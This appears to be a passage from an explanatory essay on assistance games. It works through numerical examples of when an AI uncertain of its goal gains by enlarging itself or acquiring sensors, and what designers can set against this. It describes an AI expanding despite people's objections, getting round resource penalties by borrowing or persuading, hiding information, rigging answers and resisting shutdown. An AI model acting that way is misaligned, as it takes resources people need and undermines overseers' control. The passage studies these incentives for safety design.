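In other games, compute is an obstacle. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person whose preferences can change from round to round. They give efficient methods whose average result approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would achieve. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share in every game, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Adding processors therefore won't remove the obstacle in the hardest large games, although many games are easier.

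The AI can learn faster if it and the person agree on a code that translates sequences of the person's actions into strategies for the AI. Playing 10,000 times as many rounds reduces the average shortfall from that 63% by a factor of about 10 without a code and about 100 with one.

Changing preferences also make fully updated deference less of a problem in this model. Even an AI that has learned to interpret the person perfectly needs to see their next action, because that action shows what they want now. This protection disappears if the AI can read or predict their preferences in some other way, so it may have a reason to want sensors after all.

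### When people would count growth as a harm

The analysis so far assumes that the AI loses only resources by enlarging itself. But people may object to the enlargement, for example because it takes land or electricity they need, or because they don't want a more powerful AI. If the AI's candidate goals reflect these objections, its calculation should count them against enlarging itself.

Suppose that in the running example, enlargement reveals the true goal completely but lowers utility by $d$ units if goal 2 is true. The AI gets 100 if goal 1 is true and $100-d$ if goal 2 is true. Compared with the 60 it can get by acting now, the net value of enlargement is

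$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4\,(100-d) - 60 = 40 - 0.4d$$

This is zero at $d = 100$. The AI would therefore enlarge itself even if that destroyed 90% of what it could achieve under goal 2, because under that goal it would otherwise do act A and achieve nothing.

The AI is much more careful if it can ask people. If one reliable answer lowers utility by 2, asking has a net value of 38, and enlargement is better only if $d$ is less than 5. If each answer is right only 80% of the time and uses 2 units of stock, the best stopping rule found earlier yields 89.5, a gain of 29.5, and enlargement is better only if $d$ is less than about 26.

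Giving more credence to a goal that counts expansion as a harm can strengthen an AI's motive to enlarge itself. If $p$ is the AI's credence in goal 2, the net value of enlargement is $p(100-d)$ as long as A is the best act now. If $d$ is 50, raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles this value from 10 to 20, because the expected loss from acting on the wrong goal rises by more than the expected harm from growing.

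The result is different if the objection to expansion doesn't depend on whether A or B is the true goal. Suppose the AI has 1% credence that people would regard its expansion as a loss of 5,000 under either goal. The expected loss is 50, more than the 40 it could gain, so it doesn't expand.

### What designers can set

Designers could penalize the AI for acquiring resources by subtracting some utility for each unit. Suppose the equipment that reveals its goal takes 50 units of resources and the penalty is 1 per unit. The AI won't acquire the equipment to gain 40 units of utility, but if the stakes are a hundred times larger, it gains 4,000 and the same penalty hardly matters. The penalty has to grow with the stakes, so designers need to know the scale of the AI's utilities. They also need to define what counts as acquiring something, or the AI may borrow a computer or persuade someone else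 to build one.

Penalizing every way of learning can be harmful. If asking people carried the same penalty as buying equipment, the AI might act at once on its best guess, which is wrong 40% of the time. The penalty should therefore apply to buying equipment but not to asking questions.

If the AI has some credence in goals that count expansion as a harm, its designers don't need to set an exact penalty for expansion. But evidence can remove this credence. In the example with a possible loss of 5,000, the AI would find it well worth asking whether people mind its expansion. If it concludes that they don't, its expected loss from expanding falls to zero. That is a good result if the AI has understood them, but a misleading answer or a faulty rule for interpreting answers would remove the protection completely.

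The most direct way to weaken an AI's motive to grow in order to learn is to make it easy for the AI to ask people what they prefer, because extra equipment then helps only if it adds to what their answers reveal. Easy questions also discourage some odd ways of learning. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an AI may hide information from someone because the choice they make without it reveals what they prefer. This incentive disappears if the person can tell the AI their preferences.

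But answering takes up people's time, and if designers don't count that time against the AI, it may ask questions whose answers aren't worth the time. If asking is easy, the AI also stops needing people sooner. And if its questions can influence the answers, its learning may be riggable, in which case easier asking also helps the AI get the answers it prefers.

Designers might instead exaggerate the AI's uncertainty so that it defers more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the AI less useful, especially when it has many options. Exaggerated uncertainty can also strengthen the AI's motive to grow. If the evidence justifies a credence of 0.95 in goal 1, perfect information is worth 5, but an AI whose designers hold its credence at 0.6 will value it at 40 and may buy equipment it doesn't need.

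A safer way to reduce the motive is to let the AI learn as much as possible before deployment, on equipment its designers control. The designers can then inspect what it has learned, and the AI has less to gain from having its own equipment. Some uncertainty will remain because no training covers every situation.

None of these settings makes the AI accept shutdown once it has learned all it can. Arbital suggests that this would take an AI that expects its own reasoning about its goal to go wrong, even after allowing for that expectation, and nobody knew how to build one. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a design that doesn't depend on goal uncertainty, in which agents are trained to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to run for a long or a short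 time, so it has no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown. But it still maximises expected utility in other respects. If it were unsure of its goal, it could still gain by acquiring sensors to find out, so its designers would have to deal with that motive separately.
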